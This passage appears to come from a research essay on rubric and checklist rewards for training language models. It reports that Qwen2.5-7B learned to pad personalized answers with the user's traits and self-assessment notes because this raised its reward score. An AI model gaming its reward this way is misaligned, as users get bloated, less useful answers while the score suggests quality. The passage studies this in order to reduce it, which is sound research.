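The experiments on rubric hacking show that small models learn to add material when coverage earns rewards, but not that they learn to use every item in a prompt. A rubric writer chose the points, mostly medical and scientific facts, and the user often hadn't mentioned them. A model could learn to add disclaimers to medical answers and still leave out the jam when a user lists it among the ingredients for a chicken dinner.

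The closest evidence comes from *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, in which Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to tailor answers to a user's profile. With an ordinary reward model, Qwen learned to mention the user's traits explicitly and to add notes about how well the answer reflected them, because both raised its score.

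In one of their examples, a user asks for technology-themed hotel restaurants that serve healthy light meals near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer mentions the user's Tesla and compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, which the user works with. The model was given both details, but the answer would be better without them.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the reward model with one that wrote a critique and gave separate scores for helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. The personalization score was meant to penalize answers that included too many personal facts or irrelevant ones. The average answer shrank from 995 tokens to 409, and the share of answers preferred to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length, rose from 51.8% to 59.5%. Several things changed at once, so it's hard to say how much the penalty contributed. The original reward was also based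 on preferences rather than a rubric, and the researchers didn't count how many profile facts the answers used.

Rubric training would be much more likely to cause over-inclusion if the criteria came from the list in the prompt. A model asked to turn the fridge request into a checklist might write "Does the recipe use the strawberry jam?" along with eleven similar questions. If it misread the options as requirements, training would reward recipes for using every item. The bicarbonate rubric is a small example of this problem, since it gives credit for repeating blood values that the calculation doesn't use.

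The way a checklist is written could affect how likely a model is to learn to include too much. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the checklist writer sees sample answers and lists ways they could fail. The writer might object to jam in the sauce of a sample dinner, or might treat it as a failure if a sample left the jam out.

A rubric based on a good reference answer is safer, because the reference's writer has already chosen among the ingredients. If the reference is the creamy chicken, there is no reason for the rubric to include jam. Even with this rubric, a coverage reward wouldn't penalize the model for adding jam, but a precision reward would.
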